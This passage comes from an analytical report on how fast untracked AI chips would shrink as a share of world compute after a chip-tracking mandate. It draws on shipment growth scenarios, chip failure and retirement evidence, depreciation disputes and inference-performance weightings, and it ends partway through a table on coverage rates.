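Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, is the most immediate influence on shipment growth. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Growth can be uneven around a launch, as when world shipments of compute rose 43% in one quarter at the start of 2025, as Blackwell sales took off, and 12% in the next. A strong Rubin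 launch in 2027 would add the best chips then available to the legacy stock just before mandate day.

Google's TPUs add a second source of supply. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in one quarter of 2026, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 million a quarter in mid-2025. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it makes growth in the world's compute less dependent on when Nvidia releases new chips.

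Epoch AI found in March 2026 that chip output in 2025 had been limited by memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, but not by the supply of processor dies. Memory remains short. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI buyers can outbid phone makers for some of the rest, but since they already take about half, their purchases can double only once before memory makers have to build more factories. Epoch AI also notes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that nearly all AI chips come from one company in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could stop most shipments at once, and the tracked share would then stop rising too.

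Electricity may be the tightest limit on the current trend. A Blackwell B200 draws about 475 watts per H100e and the TPU v7 about 410. A data centre uses roughly twice the power of its chips alone, so today's best hardware needs close to one kilowatt per H100e. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock would rise by about 93 million H100e between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, requiring some 90 gigawatts of new capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts current global AI power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's.

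Better chips will reduce the power required. The H100 needed 45% less power per H100e than the A100, and the B200 32% less than the H100. A similar improvement from Rubin and its rivals would bring the total down to 50–65 gigawatts, still an enormous amount to build in 18 months. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, suggests the industry is planning at roughly this scale, though such plans often slip.

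Over a longer period, the money available to buy chips limits how fast shipments can grow. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically offered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Together, these trends imply that shipments grow about 2.2-fold a year, a little below the measured rate. To keep shipments growing 2.5-fold, buyers would have to raise spending by about 90% a year, to $1.9 trillion in 2027, $3.7 trillion in 2028 and about $7 trillion in 2029. That seems out of reach unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

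According to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell assets or run down their cash to grow. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

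However, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for AI output has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it has grown a little over threefold, though its proxies for demand are rough. Even a large fall in share prices need not cancel chips already ordered, so the financing worries probably matter more for 2028 and later than for 2027.

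### Three paths to mandate day and beyond

All three paths start from 32 million H100e in mid-2026 and leave out retirements.

On the low path, spending stops growing in mid-2026, and shipments then grow only because computing power per dollar improves 30% a year. Quarterly shipments rise slowly from about 6.5 million H100e, and the stock reaches about 80 million H100e on 1 January 2028. Shipments keep growing 30% a year after that.

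The central path extends the measured trend of 2.5-fold growth a year to the end of 2027, which gives about 125 million H100e. Shipments then double in 2028 and grow 1.5-fold a year from 2029, because the spending needed to sustain 2.5-fold growth looks implausible. Even with this slowdown, spending reaches about $3 trillion in 2028.

On the high path, the stock of AI compute triples every year until the mandate takes effect, reaching about 165 million H100 equivalents. That growth rate is the top of the two- to threefold range that Epoch AI estimated from spending trends in May 2026. After the mandate, shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, and by 2029 spending on them would equal 7 or 8% of the world's economic output.

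| Path | Shipments in 2027 (million H100e) | Stock on 1 January 2028 (million H100e) | Growth in shipments from 2028 | Stock on 1 January 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 80 | 1.3-fold a year | 185 |
| Central | 75 | 125 | 2-fold in 2028, then 1.5-fold a year | 500 |
| High | 110 | 165 | 2.5-fold a year | 1,130 |

The low path is more likely than the high one because of the power and spending the high one needs. The starting stock is uncertain, perhaps by a fifth either way. An error there would change all three figures for 2028 in proportion but would not affect the tracked share. In the first year after mandate day, shipments would equal 57% of the legacy stock on the low path, 120% on the central path and about 165% on the high path. Slow growth therefore leaves the fewest untracked chips, but tracked chips take the longest to outnumber them.

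## How long older chips stay in use

The three paths above assume that every chip stays in use forever. In practice, a chip leaves the installed stock when it breaks, when it costs more to run than it earns, or when its owner wants the rack space and electricity for a newer chip.

### Chips that break

Most published failure figures come from training clusters and count faults that interrupt training. A reboot may fix such a fault, so these figures overstate how many chips fail permanently.

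*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faults unexpectedly stopped the job 419 times, and GPUs caused 268 of those stops. If each GPU-caused stop had destroyed a different chip, the cluster would have been losing chips at a rate of 11% a year.

Meta's later clusters were interrupted less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, against about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. The paper gives no time span, but its counts imply about 74 days, assuming eight GPUs per server. If so, GPU faults would have put at most 3–6% of the chips out of use per year, depending on how many of the connection faults came from the GPUs. The true share is lower, because a few bad machines fail repeatedly. The team traced 37 interruptions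 from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

The highest published failure rate is IBM's. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's report of hardware failures at 2–5% a month in its AI clusters. Without repairs, 22–46% of the hardware would have been lost within a year. But IBM sent many of the failed parts to the vendor for repair, and the rate covers hardware in general, not just chips.

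Most GPU faults are temporary. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, and a reset or reboot cleared most errors, though one reboot took 23 hours.

There is much less evidence on old chips. The best long record is from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of service and reports that reliability depended heavily on cooling. Epoch AI takes from this study an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU, yet Titan ran for nearly seven years, with three rounds of repairs, one of them to the GPU circuit boards.

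In *DumpsterCluster*, a much smaller test of even older chips, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, and ran them for a year. They logged 58 incidents and replaced one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards. Their headline failure rate of 6.25% a year counts all eight parts. The rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%, but with only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. They had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

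Breakage therefore probably removes a few per cent of AI chips a year, at least in the first several years. None of the H100 figures can cover chips much more than three years old, so failures could still rise sharply at age five or six.

### Chips that cost more to run than they earn

An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep it on as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Electricity is the easiest running cost to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and networking and other computing equipment add about 14%. Cooling and power losses multiply the total by 1.1 to 1.7. With a factor of 1.3, each H100 needs about 1.9 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 19 cents an hour.

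An H100 rents for far more than its electricity costs. A one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. It fell to $1.70 in October 2025 and recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. Electricity is about 8% of the March 2026 rent and was 11% at the low point. Electricity alone would make an H100 unprofitable only if power cost more than $1.20 per kilowatt-hour or the rent fell by over 90%. Staff, repairs and building costs lower these thresholds, but probably not by much.

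The A100 has a thinner margin than the H100. It uses about 1.2 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour, and provides less than a third of the H100's compute. If its rent were proportional to its compute, it would earn about 74 cents an hour, and electricity would take 16% of that.

A chip is no longer worth running once its electricity costs more than its output sells for, and V100s could reach that point in the US. Cao and colleagues ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on V100s and calculated that, at US prices, the electricity cost $0.20 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The cloud company Together AI was charging $0.88 per million tokens for a similar model, so even V100s could have covered their power bill. But a new Blackwell system produces a million tokens for $0.18, including the purchase price spread over three years. If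 Blackwells became plentiful enough for competition to push the price down to that level, an American owner would lose money by running V100s, while an owner in China could still cover the electricity, which the study puts at $0.07 per million tokens there.

Running costs therefore lead owners to retire chips only when newer ones are plentiful, and in 2026 newer chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that half the providers surveyed were sold out of Hopper chips (H100s and H200s). Most said that none were coming off contract, and some customers were subletting parts of the clusters they rented. Tunguz (2026), an investor, put the rent of a newer Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

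### Chips that lose their place to newer ones

If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner can add new chips only by removing old ones. Newer chips do much more work per watt, so the owner may have reason to replace old chips that are still profitable.

A site with one megawatt for its computing equipment can run about 690 H100s, which earn $1,620 an hour at the March rent, or about 480 Blackwells, which earn $1,950 an hour at the April rent. Switching to Blackwells would bring in an extra $2.9 million a year. The chips would cost about $18 million at $37,000 each, so recovering that cost would take about six years.

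But the owner can also sell the H100s. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used one at $18,500 in March 2026, so the old chips would bring in nearly $13 million and the switch would pay off in under two years. This estimate is optimistic, because new servers cost more than the chips inside them and the Blackwell rent may be a short-term price. Even so, replacing H100s makes sense at these prices mainly because the owner can resell them.

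This calculation counts a chip as retired only when nobody runs it any more. A chip that is resold and kept in use stays in the installed stock, and if it was untracked before the sale, it may well be untracked afterward. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from delivery to decommissioning by the first owner at about three years, in line with warranty periods. But a 40 GB A100 still sold for $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after its release. A V100 sold for $60, down from $10,000 at launch, and people were still buying them in batches.

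Epoch AI reasons that if data centres sell their GPUs after three years, second-hand chips can make up no more than about a twelfth of Nvidia's total compute, because that total grows 2.3-fold a year. For the first three years after a tracking mandate, though, almost all of those second-hand chips would be untracked.

A100s are more likely to actually be replaced. A megawatt of them would earn only about $800 an hour at the proportional rent above, and replacing them with Blackwells would pay off in under two years even with no resale. An A100 bought in 2021 would have been about five years old by then.

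Older chips are retired sooner when power is scarce and later when chips are scarce. A buyer who has an empty rack with power puts a new Blackwell there and leaves the H100 in place. Both power and chips are scarce in 2026, and the chip shortage seems to have had the stronger effect on H100s. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about three times as fast as the capacity to supply them, which would explain why. The power shortage could have the stronger effect by 2028 if power becomes the tighter limit.

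Owners have also replaced hardware when chips were easier to get. In late 2024 Amazon decided to retire some of its servers and networking equipment early. In a filing quoted by the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon recorded a charge of about $920 million for the quarter and cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The filing does not give the number of servers that held AI chips.

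### The dispute over useful life

The most public evidence on chip lifetimes comes from company accounts. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. For a $30,000 chip, the company records an expense of $5,000 a year if it expects the chip to last six years and $10,000 a year if it expects three, so assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher.

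Cloud companies have mostly lengthened these lives. The sources for the changes below are DSHR's Blog (2025), SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) and, for Amazon's last change, National Law Review.

| Company | Date | Accounting life of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | From 3 to 4 years |
| Microsoft | 2022 | From 4 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 2023 | From 4 to 6 years |
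| Amazon and Oracle | 2024 | From 5 to 6 years |
| Meta | January 2025 | From 5 to 5.5 years |
| Amazon | 2025 | Shortened for some servers |

Smaller companies were still following the older trend toward longer periods. The research firm Hudson Labs' table of company filings shows the cloud provider DigitalOcean moving from five years to six and the security company Zscaler from four to five.

Amazon's reversal drew little notice at first. According to the newsletter The Dig, the investor Michael Burry, who had predicted the last financial crisis, turned this accounting detail into an industry-wide argument. Burry holds that the real replacement cycle is two to three years. He estimated that using that figure would cut the large cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years from 2026.

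Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from another critic, Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and rail tracks, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years. Brightman considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expense and cost of capital.

Nvidia replied that its customers assume chips last four to six years because that is how long they have seen them stay useful. SiliconANGLE's analysts agree that GPUs last much longer than the critics claim. Their colleagues at theCUBE Research expect chips that train today's largest models to move to other work later, but also think Nvidia's faster releases will shorten the usual six-year life to about five years. Nvidia and the cloud companies both benefit from longer estimates, so the most persuasive evidence for the critics is Amazon's decision to shorten its estimate, which reduced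 its own profits.

Most of this dispute matters little for a tracking projection, because it concerns a chip's accounting life, the period over which a company spreads its cost. The projection depends on service life, which is how long the chip stays in use. Suppose a company writes off a $30,000 chip over three years, or $1.14 an hour. If the rent falls to $1.00 an hour, the chip is obsolete by Brightman's definition and has been a bad investment. But it still earns 81 cents an hour more than its electricity costs, so its owner is better off keeping it running. Old chips could therefore still be running in 2032 even if Burry is right about the profits.

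Accounting lives can also overstate how long servers stay in use. A company can scrap a server years before it is fully depreciated and take a charge, as Amazon did. Accounting lives are informative only because auditors expect them to bear some relation to how long equipment has actually lasted.

### Three survival curves

Epoch AI says the typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years. In a separate estimate of Nvidia's installed compute, it assumes that chip lifespans are normally distributed with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and it also tests means of three and nine years. These three means give short, central and long survival curves that can replace the invented figures in the earlier cohort example.

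| Curve | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 | Age 8 | Age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (mean 3 years) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Central (mean 5 years) | 98% | 91% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Long (mean 9 years) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 91% | 75% | 25% |

Epoch AI's reason for choosing five years is weak. Five years is the geometric mean of the failure intervals from Titan and Llama 3, but Epoch AI treats both intervals as lower bounds on lifespan because many of the failures were not fatal. Other evidence gives better support for the central curve. Five years is within both Epoch AI's range and the range of accounting lives, and it is roughly the age at which A100s became worth replacing at a site short of power.

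The short curve matches Burry's replacement cycle and assumes that almost nobody buys or runs the chips that first owners discard, which is inconsistent with 2026 prices for used chips. The long curve assumes that owners repair chips, resell them and keep using them for as long as the revenue covers the power bill, as some V100 owners do. The lifetimes of chips delivered in 2026 and 2027 will probably fall between the central and long curves. A cautious projection of the untracked share should lean towards the long curve, because that share stays higher when older chips last longer.

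If shipments had grown 2.5-fold a year until the mandate, then on the central curve the legacy stock would lose 4% of its compute in the first year, 9% in the second, 18% in the third and 45% in the fifth. The round-number table uses a constant 20% a year.

The choice of curve matters little if shipments keep growing, but a great deal if they level off. The next table starts from the same stock and assumes every new chip is tracked. It compares shipments that keep growing 2.5-fold a year with shipments that stay at the level of the last year before the mandate.

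| Curve | Growing shipments: years to 10% untracked | Growing shipments: years to 1% | Flat shipments: years to 10% untracked | Flat shipments: years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Central | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Long | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| No retirement | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 | 165 |

With growing shipments, going from the short curve to the long one delays the 10% mark by about seven months. It delays the 1% mark by 1.6 years, because by then every untracked chip is more than three years old, and most chips of that age have been retired under the short curve but almost none under the long one. Epoch AI similarly found that, in its model, Nvidia's total installed compute grew 2.3-fold a year whether chips lasted three, five or nine years on average.

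With flat shipments, the same change of curve more than doubles the time to 10%. A slow-growth scenario has to include retirement, because without it new chips would take 165 years to reduce the old chips' share to 1% (bottom row).

How long chips stay in use also depends on why shipments slow down. If shipments levelled off because AI companies ran out of money or customers, rental prices would fall, the least efficient chips would stop covering their costs, and the central or short curve would fit best. If a factory or memory shortage limited production instead, every working chip would be valuable and owners would repair what they had. The long curve would then fit best, and with flat shipments the untracked share would take about eight years to fall to 10%.

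## Which compute matters for frontier AI

An H100 that still works in 2032 will count as one H100e, but it may be of little use for the largest AI models of that time. H100e measures only peak speed. Chips that train and run frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) also need enough memory to hold the models, fast access to that memory and fast links to one another. Effective compute is computing power weighted by its usefulness for this work. By most weightings, old chips lose importance faster than their share of H100e suggests.

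### What operations per second leave out

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed usually determines how long that takes. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the stored context of each conversation but do relatively little arithmetic, so memory speed usually determines how long decoding takes. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip with faster memory, argues that GPUs' raw arithmetic speed keeps rising, but their speed on memory-bound work rises much less.

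Memory size matters too. Epoch AI's May study of inference, the running of trained models, uses Kimi K2.6 as an example. This open model has one trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at four bits each. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so a standard server of eight has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB after loading the model. By the study's figures, a long agent session of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB for its context, so the server can hold 31 sessions, or about four per chip. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 Blackwell chips closely enough to work as one machine. It has 13,400 GB, enough for about 2,900 sessions, or 40 per chip. That is ten times as many as an H100 can hold, though a Blackwell's peak 8-bit rate is only about 2.5 times as high.

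The H100 server is also slow with a model this large. At the memory's rated speed, reading all the weights once takes about 19 milliseconds, compared with less than one for the rack. Epoch AI calibrated its performance model on 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems reach about 30% of the rated speed. At that rate, if every token requires a full read, as Epoch AI assumes, the server would give each user about 16 tokens a second, less than half the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum. Software optimizations can recover some of the difference.

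A Blackwell chip's memory is about 2.4 times as fast as the H100's, and its arithmetic is faster by roughly the same factor. The Blackwell rack does better than the H100 server mainly because 72 chips share one copy of the model, compared with eight in the server, and sharing across that many chips requires fast links.

AI agents work through long tasks over many turns, so their conversations grow long and reuse earlier context. This makes them more demanding to run than chatbots. According to SemiAnalysis, the system must move stored context between machines, send each conversation to the machine that already holds its context, and shift some context to slower memory when the fast memory fills up.

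Training is less sensitive to memory speed than decoding is, because it processes many tokens in parallel, as prefill does. Peak operations per second are therefore a better guide to training than to inference. But the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave their processors idle. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the outcomes, also requires a lot of decoding, because the model writes a great deal of text. The number of old chips needed to match a new one therefore depends on the job.

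### Peak operations and memory speed

The simplest weighting is peak 8-bit operations per second, the measure used so far. Epoch AI considers operations per second the most useful single measure, since AI chips exist to perform operations. Analysts can apply it to every chipmaker using only sales estimates and specification sheets. Using 4-bit or 16-bit operations instead would seldom change the comparison much, because a chip's peak rate usually doubles when the numbers are half as long.

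Peak operations are a less reliable way to compare chips with very different designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which works on larger blocks of data than a GPU and gets more out of each operation per unit of data moved. Peak operations are suitable for measuring world totals and growth rates and for setting legal thresholds, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular set of old chips could run a particular model.

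An easy refinement is to add up memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write their memory, instead of compute. Epoch AI does this by multiplying each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth. In May it estimated that total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, against 3.4-fold for compute. At those rates, a fixed legacy stock would fall to 10% of bandwidth in 1.6 years and to 10% of compute in 1.9 years, a small difference. Memory size and links between chips change the answer more.

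### Inference performance

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by how much agent work they can serve. The index models each chip's output on a fixed workload, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It expresses the result in equivalents of the GB300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory than the GB200.

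Comparisons between chips mean very little unless the workload is fixed, because any system can produce more tokens in total by serving each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's newest racks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second in total and 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total and 161 for each user.

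According to Nexithon, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100, although its 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high. A million H100s equal 400,000 GB300s by peak 8-bit operations but only 40,000 by the index. The index also scores GB300s in racks of 72 about 1.9 times as high per chip as nearly the same silicon in groups of eight, purely because of the links between chips.

The index is a model's estimate, but direct tests support it. Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold gap per chip and 24-fold per megawatt. Since the H200 also has better memory than the H100, Epoch AI's ratio looks low, if anything, for this kind of work.

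Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Weighting chips by this index is right for a government worried about who could run many AI agents, but it is a much weaker guide to who could train a new model.

### Large clusters and chips that fit the model

For training, an analyst can count only chips in large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. The threshold has to rise because record-setting clusters soon become ordinary. The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. By the end of June 2026, 28 sites in Epoch AI's table of large data centres were due to be bigger than that. Together they total 7.9 million H100e, about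 a quarter of the world's stock at the time. The true share is probably higher because the table is incomplete.

The main weakness of weighting chips by cluster size is that owners can regroup their chips. Someone who bought old chips in small lots could assemble them in one building, and chips that had been given no weight would then get full weight. Developers can also train across several sites, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expects them to do more often as power runs short. Cluster size is most useful for finding the sites where a frontier training run could happen this year.

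The strictest approach counts only chips that can hold a current frontier model efficiently. A chip can abruptly stop qualifying when models outgrow it. In Nvidia's comparison of GB300 racks with eight-chip H200 servers, the racks delivered up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion. Nvidia chose the comparisons, but memory limits may explain why the gap widened. At four bits per weight, the smaller model takes up 800 GB and fits in an H200 server's 1,130 GB. The larger needs 1,400 GB, so it has to be split between servers with much slower links.

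This test suits questions about who could run a stolen or openly released frontier model at scale. But leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, so an analyst has to guess the cutoff. A small error in that guess could wrongly include or exclude millions of chips.

### How much faster the legacy share falls

If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and no chips are retired, a fixed stock of legacy chips falls to 10% of the total in 2.4 years and to 1% in 4.8 years. If capacity for AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year, the same chips fall to 10% of that capacity in 1.5 years, almost a year sooner, and to 1% in 3.0 years.

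Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, and a simplified example suggests one reason. Suppose that in mid-2025 the stock was 100 units of 8-bit compute, with 60 in older chips and 40 in newer chips that do ten times as much agent work per unit. Its agent capacity was then 460. If the stock grows to 260 units a year later and all the added units are in newer chips, agent capacity reaches 2,060, which is 4.5 times as high and close to Li's estimate. If the stock then grows 2.5-fold to 650 in the same way, agent capacity reaches 5,960, which is only 2.9 times as high. Newer chips already made up most of the 260 units, so raising their share further adds little.

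A new generation of chips can restart the process, and Nvidia's Rubin may be doing so. In benchmarks NVIDIA (2026) published in November, Rubin racks delivered five to ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 racks, depending on the model. On Kimi K3, with each user getting about 50 tokens a second, 32 Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens a second, compared with 2,210 from 48 GB300s.

For a mandate in 2028, the gap that matters is therefore the one between chips sold after mandate day and those sold just before it. The H100's weaknesses hardly matter by then, because on the central path chips delivered before 2025 make up less than 6% of the legacy stock of 125 million H100e. Much of the rest would be Blackwell, Rubin and recent Google chips.

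Suppose Rubin does five times as much agent work per H100e as everything before it, and that all 150 million H100e shipped in 2028 are Rubin or its equal. Measured in H100e, the untracked share at the end of 2028 is 45%, before retirements. The untracked share of agent capacity would be 14% if none of the chips shipped in 2027 were Rubin, 27% if half were, and 36% if all were. A mandate that takes effect just before a new generation arrives therefore leaves a much smaller share of agent capacity untracked than one that takes effect a year after. Since Rubin is already shipping, the higher figures look more realistic for 2028, and applying the 4.6-fold rate from 2028 would probably be too optimistic.

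### The frontier grows faster than the total

The legacy stock can also shrink relative to the biggest data centres and training runs. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for global shipments. The record was 80,000 H100e in August 2024, and Epoch AI's table has Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million in July 2026.

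The compute held by companies that build frontier models has also been growing faster than the industry's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold rise each year. The computation used to train a frontier language model has grown even faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% interval of four to six.

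The table applies the doubling arithmetic to each of these. For the world totals, the last two columns give the time until the legacy share falls to 10% and 1%. For the others, they give the time until the ratio of a fixed stock to the yardstick falls to a tenth and a hundredth of its value on mandate day.

| Yardstick | Growth per year | Years to a tenth | Years to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
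| World 8-bit compute | 2.6-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI's compute | 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| World capacity for AI agents | 4.6-fold | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The faster growth rates cannot last indefinitely. Training runs have grown faster than the clusters they run on, so developers must also have been training for longer, using a larger share of each cluster or getting more computation from each chip, and all of these have limits. Data on training runs are also sparse after early 2025, because leading companies disclose little.

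Known data-centre plans fall short of the trend. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach a little over 5 million H100e on 1 January 2028, but the largest in Epoch AI's table for that date is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Growing from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months means doubling about every ten months, or growing 2.2-fold a year, the same rate at which the world's total stock grows in 2028 on the central path. A company might still announce or enlarge a site in time, but it isn't safe to assume that the largest site will grow faster than the world total after mandate day.

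Frontier companies can increase their compute faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the total, so they can't do it indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If the top two together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to about the world's rate.

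### What old chips can still do

This may understate the value of old chips, because frontier companies still pay a lot for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in early 2025, and it now totals about 300,000 H100e. A chip shortage has inflated the price, but Anthropic probably wouldn't rent the site if H100s and H200s were nearly useless for its work.

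Old chips can also train models that match earlier frontier models, even when they are too slow to train the newest ones. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at a third of its peak speed would need about 87 days to perform that many operations. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run at the start of 2028 would be about 56 times as large, and the same cluster would need 13 years. With better training methods, the cluster could probably train a more capable model than Grok 4 using the same number of operations as Grok 4 did.

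Other work, such as generating practice data for another model or serving a model small enough for one server, splits easily into small jobs and needs no fast links between machines. An owner with both kinds of chip can run this work on the old ones and keep the new ones for jobs that need a whole rack. An H100 used this way may be worth nearly its full H100e, even though its value on the agent index is only a tenth of that. 8-bit compute is therefore a safer basis for estimating what untracked chips could contribute, and the agent index is better treated as an optimistic bound.

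Better software can greatly increase the output of existing chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. If such an improvement helps all chips equally, the untracked share of compute stays the same. If untracked chips supply 10 of 100 units, a twofold gain brings them to 20 of 200, which is still 10%.

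Tracked chips' share of compute does change when software speeds up one chip generation more than another. In doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the company's optimiser tripled the peak throughput of B200 chips compared with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The B200s then beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. But the comparison was between carefully tuned B200s and ordinary GB300 setups. Owners of GB300s can tune theirs too, so part of the lead would probably disappear.

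Software that makes up for a small memory may favour old chips for longer. Nexithon describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius let an eight-chip Blackwell server keep old context in shared storage. Before the change, 60% of the server's prefill work went to recomputing context it had already processed, and afterwards it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Chips with less memory run out of room sooner, so they may gain more from shared storage.

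Suppose software triples the output of untracked chips but raises that of tracked chips by only half. An untracked share of 10% then becomes 18%. At 2.6-fold growth, this twofold relative gain delays the decline in the untracked share by about nine months. Software tuning can also favor tracked chips, since some of it relies on features that only new chips have, such as fast 4-bit arithmetic.

Software gains that apply equally to tracked and untracked chips don't affect the untracked share of compute, but they increase what the untracked chips can do. If every chip's output triples, 125 million H100e of untracked chips can run three times as many agents as they could on mandate day. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because smaller models catch up with older large ones.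 A government trying to keep a particular dangerous capability off untracked chips therefore could not rely on their falling share, because each year fewer of those chips would be needed to provide that capability.

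## Which new chips a mandate reaches and which old ones can be added

The retirement tables assume that a mandate tracks every chip delivered after mandate day, which no real law would achieve. At 90% coverage, the untracked share never falls below 10%, however fast compute grows.

The next table applies the steady formula, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year and owners retiring nothing.

| Coverage rate | Years to 50% untracked | Years to 10% | Years to 5% | Lowest the untracked share can go |
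|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0% |
| 97% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3% |
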